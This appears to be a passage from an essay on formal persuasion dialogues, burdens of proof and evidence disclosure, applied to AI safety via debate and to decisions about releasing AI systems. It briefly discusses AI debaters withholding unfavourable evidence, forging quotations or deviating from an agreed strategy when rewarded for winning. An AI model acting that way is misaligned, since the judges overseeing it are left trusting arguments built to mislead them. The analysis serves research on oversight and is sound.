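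After move 7, for example, nobody has replied to Paul's point about newspapers, so it is in and move 5 is out. Move 5 was the only attack on Paul's argument about the airbag, so that argument is in, Olga's question is out, and Paul's claim is in. Olga then attacks the airbag argument in a different way instead of replying to the point about newspapers, and Paul's claim is out again.

Paul gave up when he could still have replied that people who own fast cars can drive them slowly. That reply would have put him ahead, and Olga could then have attacked it, gone back to defend the newspapers, or looked for a third problem with the car.

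Prakken adds a rule of relevance, under which a player may reply to a move only if knocking that move out would make the player the current winner. For example, after move 8, Paul may not give another reason to distrust the newspapers, because the newspaper argument is already out and the argument about speed would still stand. Under this rule, each turn consists of any number of surrenders and then at most one attack, and every attack changes the current winner.

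Stricter rules can make ordinary conversations impossible. In Walton and Krabbe's 1995 system, a player must concede or challenge every premise of the other's last argument, including unstated ones, and may not give counterarguments. Olga would have to immediately concede or challenge Paul's unstated premise that if the car has an airbag, it is safe. If she concedes it, she must also concede that the car is safe, because she has already granted that it has an airbag. If she challenges it, Paul must defend it, which he never does in the original conversation. She cannot accept that airbags usually make cars safe and then explain why this car is an exception.

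In a finite dialogue, the rule for the current winner always gives exactly one result. Moves with no replies are in, which determines the status of the moves they reply to, and so on back to the first move.

In an infinite dialogue, the rule may allow more than one labelling. Suppose each move attacks the one before it, and the chain never ends. We could label all of Paul's moves in and all of Olga's out. This obeys the rule, because the only attack on each of Paul's moves is out, and each of Olga's moves faces an attack that is in. Swapping the labels also obeys the rule, for the same reasons. There is no last move to start from, so nothing favours one labelling over the other.

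### How such a dialogue ends

Paul and Olga's dialogue ends because Paul changes his position. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the dialogue ends as soon as the proponent retracts the main claim or the opponent concedes it. But the rules don't force either player to do this, and a stubborn player can continue as long as a legal move remains.

On a finite framework, the grounded game always terminates, meaning that it runs out of legal moves, but an open dialogue may go on forever. Suppose that at move 4 Olga asks why she should believe that the car has an airbag. Paul says that the brochure lists one. She asks why she should believe the brochure, he says that the manufacturer checks it, and she asks why she should believe that. Each question is a legal attack and makes Olga the current winner until Paul answers it. Without knowing anything about cars, she can avoid losing by continuing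 to ask, and she wins if Paul runs out of reasons.

Prakken calls this filibustering. Mackenzie's 1979 system tried to ban circular arguments, but such a ban does not prevent filibustering, since Paul can give a new premise every time. One remedy is to agree at the outset on some facts that nobody may challenge. Another is a third party who can reverse the burden of proof, so that Olga has to argue that there is no airbag.

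Prakken notes that one can generally prove termination only if the players must take their premises from an agreed body of facts or from their own stock of beliefs. Even then, the rules may have to ban repetition. *An axiomatic approach for persuasion dialogs* (Amgoud and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2013) makes finiteness one of six requirements for any system of public persuasion, and applies it to the content of each move as well as to the number of moves. If content were not limited, a player could assert "x and x and x..." without ever finishing the sentence.

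A proof of termination that assumes a fixed set of premises does not cover most real disputes, because people can introduce new ones at any time. Those disputes usually end for other reasons, such as a deadline or a chairman's decision to close the meeting. *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* (Prakken, 2001) leaves the ending to the context of the dispute, such as a negotiation in which it arose. Since the dispute may be stopped from outside at any stage, it matters who is winning at each one.

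Fixing the number of moves, as in AI safety via debate, can make the outcome arbitrary. Under the rule of relevance, every attack puts the attacker ahead, so whoever attacked last before the cut-off wins. Paul would have won his dialogue with Olga if the limit had been seven moves, and Olga would have won if it had been eight. To learn more than who attacked last, a judge has to determine whether the other side could have answered that attack.

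### Soundness and fairness

Prakken's 2001 paper defines the information base of a dispute as the arguments that the players have put forward, any that they accepted at the start, and those that follow from these. The paper leaves open what counts as following, since different disputes call for different choices. In some civil cases, an argument that neither party stated is legally irrelevant. In other settings, one might count whatever a computer can derive in a reasonable time, or everything that follows logically. A player wins if it is the opponent's turn and the opponent has no legal reply that uses only the information base.

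The rules of a dispute have *dialogue soundness* if, whenever the proponent wins, the information base justifies the proponent's initial argument. "Justifies" here means that the proponent would have a winning strategy in the underlying argument game, such as the grounded game, if it were played on the information base.

They have *dialogue fairness* if, once the information base justifies the initial argument, the proponent can win every continuation in which nobody adds new information. Suppose both sides accept from the start that B attacks A and that C attacks B. If Paul puts forward A, the information already justifies it, but Olga can still reply with B. Fairness requires only that Paul can then answer with C. The definition excludes cases in which every winning strategy has infinitely many branches, because nobody could finish such a dispute.

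(Strictly, Prakken's definition requires this only at the stage where the information first justifies the argument. His theorem proves more, namely that the proponent can win from any stage at which it does, and this stronger property is the one discussed below.)

The order in which information arrives can cause trouble for both properties. Suppose the dispute about the car goes differently:

1. Paul argues that his car is safe because it has an airbag.
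2. Olga replies that an airbag does not make it safe, because a newspaper's website reported that airbags explode.
3. Paul replies that the website later published a correction, which withdrew the report.
4. Olga replies that hackers controlled the website at the time, so nothing on it was reliable.

Olga's last point defeats the correction, but it also defeats her own report, which appeared on the same website. The information therefore justifies Paul's argument. But if the rules allow only one reply to each move, Paul cannot use the point about the hackers against the report, because he has already answered it with the correction. Such rules are unfair because they let Olga win even though the information supports Paul.

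Suppose instead that the rules allow a player to go back to an earlier point in the current line of argument and try a different reply. The dispute can then continue:

5. Paul goes back to the report and replies that it was unreliable, because hackers controlled the website.
6. Olga replies that the hackers had attacked a different newspaper.

If the hackers attacked a different newspaper, the correction is reliable and defeats the report. The grounded extension then contains the correction, the airbag argument and Olga's point about the different newspaper, so the information still justifies Paul's argument. To show this, Paul has to use Olga's point from step 6 against her argument in step 4. But step 4 belongs to a line of argument that he abandoned at step 5, and the rules do not let him return to it. Prakken's 2001 paper gives an abstract example with this structure.

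Letting Paul jump would not be enough under an earlier system of Prakken's, which required each move to leave the speaker's commitments consistent. At step 5, Paul committed himself to the claim that hackers controlled the website, and he now needs to say that they did not. He cannot withdraw the claim either, because the table of replies lets a player retract only when the other player asks why, and Olga gave a counterargument instead. The consistency rule therefore makes Paul lose, even though everything the two of them have said favours him.

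If the set of arguments had been fixed, Paul would have answered the report with the correction, and the hacker argument with the one about the different newspaper. He would never have had to rely on the hacker argument himself. In the open dispute, each of his moves was sensible given what he had heard so far.

New information can also make the rules unsound. Suppose Paul answers the newspaper report with a crash study that is favorable to airbags but lists his model among the cars most likely to roll over. The study gives Olga a good reason to reject his first argument, but if she may reply to that argument only once, she has already used her reply on the newspaper report. Paul then wins even though the study he cited counts against his claim.

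Prakken solves this by letting players reply to any earlier move, as long as the reply is relevant. In the dispute about the website, Paul can reply to step 4 by saying that the hackers attacked a different newspaper. Step 4 is then out, the correction is in, the report is out and the airbag argument is in. Olga cannot reply without new information, so Paul wins. The 2001 paper proves that such rules have both properties.

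- **Soundness.** If Paul has won, his first move is in, so he has a reply to each attack on it that is itself in. The same is true of each attack on those replies, and so on until Olga has nothing to add from the information base. Paul's replies together are a winning strategy in the underlying game.
- **Fairness.** If the information justifies Paul's argument, he has a winning strategy in the underlying game and can always return to it. Olga may instead attack moves that he made outside this strategy. But he does not need those moves, so he never has to defend them, and there are only finitely many of them for her to attack. Eventually she has to deal with the strategy itself.

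Prakken admits that so much freedom to jump between topics may make a debate less focused and perhaps worse, but he accepts this for the sake of fairness. When people need a quick decision, rules that allow one reply each may still be better, because they make the players give their strongest arguments first.

### When the current winner is the right one

The theorems of 2001 concern a player whose adversary has no answer in the information base. In the 2005 framework, the current winner depends only on the moves the players have made, so a decisive argument that nobody has made has no effect. Prakken proves that the proponent is the current winner if and only if the information put forward justifies the claim, provided that the dialogue is finite, nobody has surrendered, and the dialogue is *logically completed*, meaning that the players have made every argument implied by what they have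 said.

Each condition rules out a way in which the result could differ from what the information supports. In an infinite dialogue, the current winner may not be well defined. A player who surrenders loses whatever the evidence, so Paul loses when he retracts his claim at move 9, even if he had a good reply about driving slowly. Without logical completion, the current winner may be someone whose case the other side could defeat by combining two earlier remarks. An argument also has to be used in the right place. At step 6 of the dispute about the website, the players had already mentioned the different newspaper, but this didn't help Paul until he used it against step 4.

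Logical completion is a demanding condition because, as Amgoud and Dupin de Saint-Cyr point out, in most classical logics one can build infinitely many arguments from a finite set of premises. Most of them are useless, such as the argument that Paul's car either has an airbag or can fly, but it is hard to be sure that none of the unstated ones matters. Prakken notes that if the logic used to build arguments is undecidable, which means that no procedure can always tell what follows from what, then no general procedure will find the counterarguments either. In a debate between AI systems, a judge who sees one side ahead at the end will usually not know whether the dialogue is logically completed. The best evidence that it is completed is that an able adversary had every incentive to raise any missing argument that mattered and raised none.

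One could avoid the problem by ignoring the course of the dialogue. A referee would collect everything the players said, compute the grounded extension, and declare the proponent the winner if the extension contains an argument for the claim. Several systems, including Gordon's and one by the computer scientist Ronald Loui, define winning in roughly this way, and they are sound and fair by definition. Prakken objects that the players have in effect already done part of the computation by arguing, and the referee discards that work. He adds that the verdict may mean little to people who do not know the logic. He also argues that if only the information matters, the players might as well state it in any order, whereas rules about replies force them to think about why one argument beats another. These objections are good ones when the disputants are students or negotiators, but weaker when the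 only aim is a correct verdict and a computer can reach it with little computation, although the computer must still identify all the attacks correctly.

### Whose information counts

Soundness and fairness concern the information that the players put forward, but a person who relies on the outcome may care more about what the players know. If Paul has a recall notice for his car and Olga has never heard of it, he can win a sound, fair and logically completed dialogue with a false claim by not mentioning the notice.

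In the systems of Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, which Prakken's 2006 review describes, each player has private beliefs and an attitude that determines what she may assert. A confident player may assert anything for which she can construct an argument. A careful player may do so only if she cannot construct a stronger counterargument, and a thoughtful player only if her argument is in the grounded extension of the arguments available to her. Similar attitudes determine when a player must accept what the other says. Because the players draw on their own beliefs and may not repeat themselves, the dialogues end, usually soon. These strong assumptions also make it possible to prove results about the outcome. For one protocol, by Parsons and Peter McBurney, if the dialogue ends with both players committed to a claim, their combined beliefs support it. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud proved that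 this sometimes fails for another protocol.

The players may also fail to agree on something that their combined beliefs support. Suppose Wilma believes that the lights in a shop are off and that this means it is closed. Bob has a weaker belief that it is open. The dialogue, which follows an example in Prakken's review, goes like this:

1. Wilma claims that the shop is closed.
2. Bob has a cautious attitude and a reason to think otherwise, so he has to claim that it is open.
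3. Wilma may not repeat her claim, so she asks why.
4. Bob gives the only reason he has, which is that it is open.
5. Neither has a move that would not repeat an earlier one, and the dialogue ends without agreement.

Wilma never gets to mention the lights. Prakken finds the same fault when he applies this protocol to Paul and Olga, where only Olga gets to develop an argument if she is confident, and only Paul does if she is thoughtful. Both dialogues terminate, as they must under the theory, without settling anything.

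The rules also refer to the players' private beliefs, so an observer cannot tell from the transcript whether the players followed the rules. This is a serious problem for a judge who has only the transcript and cannot inspect the beliefs of the two debating systems, though it may not matter to a programmer who designs both agents and can make them comply.

Elizabeth Black and Anthony Hunter obtained a stronger result in *An Inquiry Dialogue System* (2009) by having two agents cooperate instead of compete. The agents try either to construct an argument that neither could construct alone or to work out whether an argument survives all the objections that the two of them can find. The system's rules determine which moves are legal, and a strategy selects exactly one of them at each turn. Black and Hunter prove that the outcome matches the one that would follow from pooling everything both agents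 believe. An agent in Paul's position who had a recall notice would therefore produce it as soon as it became relevant. The proof depends on the agents following the strategy, but an agent rewarded for winning has a reason to deviate from it.

Amgoud and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, by contrast, think that a realistic model of public persuasion must leave room for concealment. They require that in some dialogues a player changes the winner by withholding an argument. They also require that every claim that is neither a tautology nor a contradiction be accepted at the end of some legal dialogue and rejected at the end of another. These requirements suit a model of an election debate, in which the result depends on the candidates' skill. In any system that meets them, therefore, the rules alone cannot make the true side win.

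Fan and Toni (2014), in *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, do not require the agents to be honest. The agents may even make up rules that they do not believe. They build a shared argumentation framework piece by piece, by stating rules, making assumptions and saying what would contradict each assumption. Fan and Toni then prove that if the dialogue meets certain conditions, its claim is acceptable in the framework that the agents have built. The main conditions are these:

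- The side defending the claim has an answer to every completed attack.
- That side never relies on an assumption that it also attacks.
- The dialogue is *exhaustive*, which means that if an agent has stated a rule or an assumption once, the agents have also stated it everywhere else that it applies and the rules permit it.

Exhaustiveness plays much the same role here as logical completion does for Prakken, and it also does not require anyone to reveal what they have withheld. Fan and Toni prove versions of the result for the grounded extension, for the more permissive standard of admissible sets, and for a standard in between. The defending side may also pursue several lines of support at once and needs only one of them to succeed.

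Fan and Toni illustrate the theory with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a jury has to decide whether a boy committed a murder. Two jurors start from the claim that the boy is innocent, assuming that nobody has proved him guilty. Two witnesses testified against him, and either one's testimony would prove his guilt if it were believable. The jurors agree that witness 1 is not believable, because witness 2 contradicts him, and that witness 2 is not believable, because she has poor eyesight. Nothing in the framework attacks either point. The claim that the boy is innocent is in the grounded extension, and the dialogue meets all of Fan and Toni's conditions.

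This reasoning is odd, however, because the jurors reject witness 1 on the word of witness 2, and then reject witness 2 because she cannot see properly. A juror could have said that witness 2's contradiction counts against witness 1 only if witness 2 is believable. If that rule replaced the original one, witness 2's poor eyesight would remove the only reason to doubt witness 1, his testimony would stand, and the claim of innocence would fail. The theorem would still be correct, since it guarantees only that the claim is acceptable given the rules the jurors stated.

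## Burden of proof: who loses when neither side has shown its case

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence falls short of the required standard. The two jurors in *Twelve Angry Men* assumed the boy was innocent unless somebody proved him guilty, so they only had to discredit the two witnesses. If they had needed positive evidence of his innocence, the same arguments would have failed on the same facts, because a witness's poor eyesight is not evidence that the boy was somewhere else.

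Under the rules of the standard grounded game, the proponent loses ties, as with the two arguments about Nixon. Prakken (2008), in *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues*, observes that the proponent therefore has the burden of proof for every claim he makes. Courts instead divide the burden between the parties, issue by issue, and lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean several different things.

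### Three burdens

Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (2009), distinguish these:

- The *burden of production* is the task of offering some evidence on an issue. If the side with this burden offers too little, the judge decides the issue against it as a matter of law. The standard is low, for example that reasonable people could disagree after hearing the evidence.
- The *burden of persuasion* is the task of convincing the judge or jury to the required degree by the end of the case. The side with this burden loses the issue if it fails.
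- The *tactical burden* is on whichever side would probably lose if the case stopped now.

The law assigns the burdens of production and persuasion. Nobody assigns the tactical burden, which depends on how the argument has gone so far.

The main example is a murder trial. An intentional killing is murder unless it was self-defence. The prosecution has to produce evidence of a killing and of intent. It cannot anticipate every defence, so the accused has to produce some evidence of self-defence. Once he has done so, the prosecution must persuade the jury that he did not act in self-defence.

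| What happens | Tactical burden afterwards | Burden of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| The prosecution proves a killing with intent | Defence | Prosecution |
| A witness says that the victim threatened the accused with a knife | Prosecution | Prosecution |
| A second witness says that the accused had time to run away | Defence | Prosecution |
| The defence shows that the second witness is a friend of the victim | Prosecution | Prosecution |

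The tactical burden moves to the other side at every step. It is always on the side that is not the current winner, as defined in the previous section, except that here the lawyers have to guess how the jury will weigh the evidence.

The burden of persuasion does not shift from one side to the other, but it affects how much each side has to do. The defence only needs to raise a reasonable doubt, and a mutual attack like the one between the arguments about Nixon is enough for that. The prosecution has to remove the doubt, which requires a one-way attack.

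In civil cases, a party who relies on a legal exception usually has both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion for it. If a woman says she was insane when she accepted an offer, and the evidence about her sanity is evenly balanced, the contract stands. The standard argument game cannot represent this because it puts every burden on one player. Prakken modified the game so that the same party can be the proponent of one statement and the opponent of another.

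### What an unmet burden establishes

Failing to prove a claim does not usually establish its opposite. Prakken and Sartor describe an exception, which they call an inverted burden, in *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation*. In their example, a patient sues a doctor after an operation. Under Italian law, they say, the doctor has to prove that he was not negligent. If the patient's argument for negligence and the doctor's argument against it both have a weight of 0.5, the doctor has not met his burden, so the court treats negligence as established and the patient gets compensation.

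If the burden is not inverted, the same two arguments leave negligence undecided. The patient's claim for compensation is then undecided too, and she loses because she has the burden of persuasion for that claim.

The same distinction applies to a debate about an AI system. Someone who concludes that the system is dangerous because its defenders lost has treated the defenders' burden as inverted, perhaps without noticing.

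### Premises and proof standards in Carneades

*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) builds burdens of proof into the evaluation of arguments. The result in a Dung framework depends only on which arguments attack which, but in Carneades it also depends on whether anyone has questioned a statement, which side has to support it, and how strong the support must be.

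Each argument can have three types of premise:

- An *ordinary premise* needs support from the start, unless the judge or the other side has accepted it.
- An *assumption* holds until someone questions it. After that, the side using the argument has to support it.
- An *exception* blocks the argument, but only if the other side supports the exception with evidence.

Suppose Paul cites an engineer who says that his car is safe. The ordinary premises of his argument are that she is an expert on cars and that she said this. One assumption is that she based her opinion on evidence, and Olga can make Paul defend this just by asking about it. One exception is that the engineer is unreliable, and Olga has to produce evidence for this, such as a mistake the engineer made in an earlier case. This also limits filibustering, because Olga can't raise an exception just by asking "how do you know?"

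In the 2007 model, every statement has one of three proof standards, the weakest of which is a "scintilla of evidence". The model does not include "beyond reasonable doubt", which was left for later work. A later version, which Prakken and Sartor summarise, gives each argument a numerical weight and adds standards based on thresholds. The audience supplies the weights and the thresholds.

Suppose Paul's only argument is a crash test, with a weight of 0.8, and Olga's only argument is a set of newspaper reports about exploding airbags, with a weight of 0.3. The results below use thresholds chosen for illustration.

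| Standard | What a claim needs | "The car is safe" | "The car is not safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one argument whose premises hold | Accepted | Accepted |
| Preponderance of the evidence | An argument heavier than any on the other side | Accepted | Not accepted |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Also a weight above 0.6 and a lead of more than 0.4 | Accepted | Not accepted |
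| Beyond reasonable doubt | Also no opposing argument with a weight of 0.2 or more | Not accepted | Not accepted |

The same two arguments can support both claims, one claim or neither, depending on the standard of proof. Two contradictory claims can both meet the "scintilla of evidence" standard, because it tests whether an issue deserves a hearing. Gordon and colleagues mention O. J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder in a criminal court but later lost a civil case over the same killings.

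Now suppose Paul proves that newspapers are unreliable about technology. This is an exception to Olga's argument, so her argument no longer applies. Nothing opposes the crash test, and Paul's claim meets all four standards.

These standards compare only the heaviest argument on each side. Five independent witnesses with a weight of 0.3 each would lose to one document with a weight of 0.4, unless someone first combined their testimony into a single argument. Prakken has shown how to do this in a related system.

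Prakken and Sartor also object that Carneades handles criminal trials awkwardly. Self-defence has to begin as an exception, so that the accused must raise it. Once he does, the user must rewrite the prosecution's argument to make the *absence* of self-defence an ordinary premise. Otherwise, any remaining doubt about self-defence would count against the accused.

### A verdict without new evidence

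The earlier example of Dixon, the Quaker and Republican from Chicago, shows how much can depend on the burden of proof. The grounded extension left undecided whether he is a pacifist and whether he has a gun.

In Carneades, with preponderance of the evidence as the standard for every statement, the claim that Dixon is a pacifist fails because the arguments for and against it have equal weight. The argument that he owns no gun has this claim as a premise, so it fails too. The argument from living in Chicago is then unopposed, and Carneades accepts that Dixon owns a gun. If the argument from living in Chicago had "Dixon is not a pacifist" as an ordinary premise, that premise would also fail, and Carneades would not accept that he owns a gun. The evidence about Dixon is the same in both cases, but in the second, the side arguing that he owns a gun must also prove that he is not a pacifist.

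Gordon and colleagues defend this kind of result. They argue that whoever relied on Dixon's pacifism had the burden of proving it and did not, so it is reasonable to ignore the argument. Other logicians reply that an undecided "zombie" argument should still be able to interfere with other arguments. Gordon and colleagues seem right about courts, which have to reach a decision. But a person who wants to know whether Dixon owns a gun should not become more confident because of a rule about who had to prove what.

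*Presumptive Reasoning and the Pragmatics of Assent* (1998) describes, and then challenges, a traditional distinction between justifying the truth of a claim and justifying its acceptance. In the traditional view, truth is independent of us, while acceptance is a choice that we justify by weighing its benefits and harms. The distinction is useful here even if it has problems, because we can calculate how the harms affect the choice.

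The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* does this for trials. More generally, let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, given everything the judge has heard. Let *a* be the cost of accepting the claim if it is false, and *r* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *a*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *r*. Accepting is cheaper when

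(1 − *p*) × *a* < *p* × *r*, which is the same as *p* > *a* / (*a* + *r*).

If it is nine times as bad to convict an innocent person as to acquit a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 9/10, or 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, it is 0.5. (A fuller calculation would include the benefits of correct decisions.)

Suppose two judges hear a debate about releasing an AI system, and both conclude that the system is 95% likely to be safe. Both rate the harm of withholding a safe system at 1, but the first rates the harm of releasing an unsafe system at 9 and the second rates it at 99.

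| | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of withholding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | Release |
| Second judge | 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | Withhold |

The judges agree about the facts but reach opposite verdicts. The second verdict does not mean that the system is probably unsafe.

A high threshold can also make a procedure wrong more often. Suppose there are 100 claims, each with an 80% chance of being true. A judge with a threshold of 0.5 accepts them all and should expect 20 mistakes. A judge with a threshold of 0.9 rejects them all and should expect 80. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the first judge's mistakes have a total weight of 180 and the second's a total weight of 80, so the second judge does better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a threshold of 0.5 always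 minimises the expected number of errors. People who set a higher one give up some accuracy to avoid the more serious kind of error.

In AI safety via debate, a judge who picks whichever of two opposite answers seems more likely to be true is using a threshold of 0.5. That threshold may be sensible for rewarding the agents in training, but it is a poor one for deciding whether to release something dangerous. It would be better if the judge reported a probability and the people who have to act on it chose the threshold. They could then argue about the consequences of a wrong decision separately from the facts.

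Some legal scholars doubt that a high probability alone is ever enough to meet the burden of proof. In a well-known puzzle, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and there is no evidence about which prisoner took no part. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people would not convict him. A company that had not tested its AI system could similarly argue that the system is probably safe because 99 of the last 100 AI systems did no serious harm. One response in the literature is that a verdict should rest on all the evidence that a conscientious investigation would find. This answers the company's argument, since it could have run the tests, but helps little with the prisoners, since there is no more evidence to find.

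### Flaws are easier to prove than their absence

Some claims are much easier to prove than their opposites. One can prove that a program has a flaw by producing a single input on which it fails. Proving that it has none requires checking every input or finding a general argument that covers them all, and a single failed search is only weak evidence that no flaw exists.

When Gordon and colleagues assign the burden of production, they treat an expert's unreliability as an exception because it is easier to give instances of unreliable behaviour than to prove that there have been none.

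If a critic would gain from finding a flaw and reports none, the debate still supplies some evidence that there is no flaw. The strength of that evidence depends on how good she is at finding flaws. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 AI systems have a serious flaw. A critic who finds 90% of such flaws will catch 180 of these systems and miss 20. She will raise no objection to those 20 or to the 800 sound systems, so a system she doesn't object to is about 98% likely to be sound. A critic who finds only 30% of the flaws will miss 140, so a system she doesn't object to is only about 85% likely to be sound.

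The better critic's silence would satisfy the first of the two judges above, whose threshold was 0.9. It would not satisfy the second, whose threshold was 0.99. To satisfy that judge, a critic would have to find about 96% of the flaws. (All this assumes that the critic never persuades anyone of a flaw that does not exist.)

One can also divide a safety claim into parts, but the doubts about each part add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a plaintiff who has to prove two independent claims and shows each to be 70% likely. Each is more likely than not, but the chance that both are true is only 49%. If a system has ten independent components, each 90% likely to be sound, the chance that all ten are sound is about 35%. To raise that chance to 90%, each component would have to be about 99% likely to be sound. In Carneades, an argument applies once each premise meets its own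 standard of proof, so ten premises that each just meet a standard of 90% could support a conclusion that is probably false. A judge can avoid this by assessing the whole claim against all the evidence.

A weaker claim may be easier to prove. If a system fails in more than one in 1,000 uses, 3,000 independent tests will reveal a failure about 95% of the time. A clean record in 3,000 tests is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, provided the tests resemble real use and the system behaves the same way in both. But it does not show that the system has no flaw, because at just under that rate, a system used a million times a day could still fail almost 1,000 times a day.

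### Who should have to show that a system is safe

Prakken argues that the judge must ultimately decide who has the burden of proof, since the logical form of a claim cannot determine it. A party may therefore have to prove a negative. In his imaginary contract case, the plaintiff produces a document with the defendant's signature, and the judge rules that the plaintiff must prove the signature authentic. The defendant then produces what looks like an official court document saying that she was insane. Because of its appearance, the judge rules that the plaintiff must prove that it is *not* a court document. The difficulty of proving a claim is one of the reasons to consider in such a decision.

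Suppose a company says that its AI system is safe to release, and critics disagree. If an unsafe release would do much more harm than a delay, the calculation above gives a threshold well over 0.5. The company should then lose if the evidence is balanced or even somewhat in its favour. For a system that suggests film titles, delay might do more harm than an unsafe release, and the critics should then have the burden.

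The company also has better access to the evidence, including its training records and internal tests. As Gordon and colleagues note, civil procedure sometimes puts the burden of proof on the party with better access. The Italian rule about doctors is a precedent for asking someone to prove a negative. There too, the doctor usually knows more than an unconscious patient about what happened during the operation.

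Putting the burden on the company gives it a reason to investigate and publish what it finds, because it cannot win by saying nothing. If the critics had the burden, a company that tested and disclosed nothing might win because the critics had too little evidence. The company may still hide unfavourable results, as Paul could hide his recall notice.

The main objection is that the burden may be impossible to meet. A company that has to prove with certainty that its system has no flaws will always lose. The safest system and the most dangerous one would get the same verdict, so nobody could learn anything from it, and the company would have no reason to spend money on making its system safer. People who want this outcome want a ban, and they can argue for one without debating particular systems. Even criminal courts do not demand absolute certainty, which the legal publisher Nolo describes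 as an impossible burden.

The burden of proof could be divided as it is in the murder trial. The company would have to persuade the judge of a limited claim, such as a maximum failure rate in a stated use, with the kind of organised argument that engineers call a safety case. A critic who alleged a particular flaw would have the burden of producing some evidence of it, so she could not win just by asking how the company knew there were no other flaws. Once she had done so, the company would have to persuade the judge that the flaw did not exist or did not matter.

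This arrangement works only if the critic can find flaws. If she cannot examine the system, or lacks the time or skill, she will often fail to meet even the low standard for production, and her silence will be weak evidence of safety. Some debate protocols, described in a later section, therefore reject a claim if the argument for it is unstable, even if nobody has identified an error.

Some kinds of failure may also have no known good test. The company may then be unable to prove even a limited claim, even though its system is safe. If a mistaken release would do enough harm, it is still right to withhold the system, but the verdict results from a lack of good tests and is not evidence that the system is dangerous.

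## Debaters who hold evidence the judge lacks

Paul could hide his car's recall notice because Olga had never heard of it. If she had held a copy, she would have shown it to the judge, because it would have won her the dispute. Economists have worked out when such self-interest brings out the facts, usually assuming that a party can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

### What silence reveals

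Sometimes one self-interested party is enough. Suppose Paul wants to sell his car and has a mechanic's report that scores the car from 1 to 5. Each point is worth $1,000 to a buyer, all five scores are equally likely, and the buyer knows that Paul has the report.

1. If sellers never showed their reports, a buyer would offer the average value, $3,000.
2. A seller with a 4 or a 5 can get more by showing his report, so he does.
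3. Silence now means a score of 1, 2 or 3. The offer to silent sellers drops to $2,000, and a seller with a 3 shows his report.
4. Silence now means 1 or 2. The offer drops to $1,500, and a seller with a 2 shows his report.
5. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, so the buyer knows their score too.

Economists call this unravelling and often credit it to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), among other papers. It works only if the buyer knows that Paul has a report, what the report measures and that Paul wants a high price, and then thinks through all five steps. A buyer who infers nothing from Paul's silence would pay $3,000 for the worst car on the market.

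### What competition adds

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the judge is shrewd and well informed, like the buyer above. If the judge is neither, competition is not generally sufficient. For example, two dealers who sell the same model compete for customers, but both will keep quiet about its recall. Competition can make up for a judge's ignorance and naivety, however, if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

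The argument works even for a judge who takes all evidence at face value:

1. Suppose the judge is about to make a decision that is wrong, given everything the parties know.
2. Then the judge must be missing some fact that would change the decision.
3. Because the parties' interests are opposed, at least one of them would prefer the right decision.
4. That party can prove the missing fact, and nobody can forge evidence against it.
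5. So the party proves it, and the judge changes the decision.

If Olga is buying Paul's car and a judge sets the price, Olga will produce the mechanic's report when the price is too high, and Paul will produce it when the price is too low, so neither needs to be honest by nature. The conclusion is stronger than dialogue soundness because it covers everything the players know, not only the information they put forward.

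Step 3 fails if nobody gains from the truth. Step 4 fails if the party who would gain does not know the fact, cannot prove it, or faces a convincing forgery.

Much real evidence can be forged at a price. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, models legal proceedings in which the cost of producing evidence depends on how the party has behaved. For example, a careful driver might get a service record with a phone call, while a careless one would have to pay a forger. Either could produce the record, but if the forger charges more than the careless driver stands to gain, only the careful driver will, and the judge can tell them apart. By this standard, text alone is poor evidence in a debate between language models, because a model can write a false quotation as easily as a true one, so the judge has to be able to look quotations up.

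### Refuting a claim without proving the truth

The argument above assumes that a party can prove exactly what the judge needs to know. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) shows that being able to prove much less can be enough.

Suppose there is no mechanic's report, but Paul and Olga both know the car's condition. Olga can disprove scores that are too high, for example with a photograph of rust that rules out a 5, but she cannot prove the true score. The judge asks Paul for the exact score and believes his answer unless Olga refutes it. If Paul claims too much, Olga refutes him and he gets the lowest price, $1,000. If he claims too little, he loses money. He therefore does best to give the true score, which Olga cannot refute, and the judge learns it although nobody has proved it.

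This rule still relies on the judge knowing that Paul wants a high price. Lipman and Seppi looked for rules that lead to full and correct conclusions even when the judge knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They found that if the judge knows only that those preferences conflict, the speakers need to be able to prove surprisingly little. In an earlier working paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, they list trials, lobbying, political debates and contests for control of a company as situations of this general kind.

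Irving and colleagues similarly conjectured that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the example, an honest debater must be able to refute every false claim that would help her opponent, though she does not have to establish the truth. Whether she can do so depends on the subject, and the theorem cannot guarantee it.

### A judge who can hear only two arguments

A judge may not have time to hear all the evidence. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) works out the best rules for a small example of this problem. In the model, five aspects of a question each favour one of two sides, and the right answer is the side that most of them favour. Both debaters know which side each aspect favours. The judge does not know this and can hear only two arguments. A debater can prove that an aspect favours her, but she cannot lie or present an aspect that favours her adversary.

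Suppose Paul and Olga are debating whether Paul's car is safe, and there are five inspection reports, numbered 1 to 5. Each report can favour either of them, which makes 32 possible combinations. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for debate rules that give the wrong verdict in as few combinations as possible.

| Procedure | Fewest mistakes in 32 combinations |
|---|---|
| One debater shows two reports | 4 |
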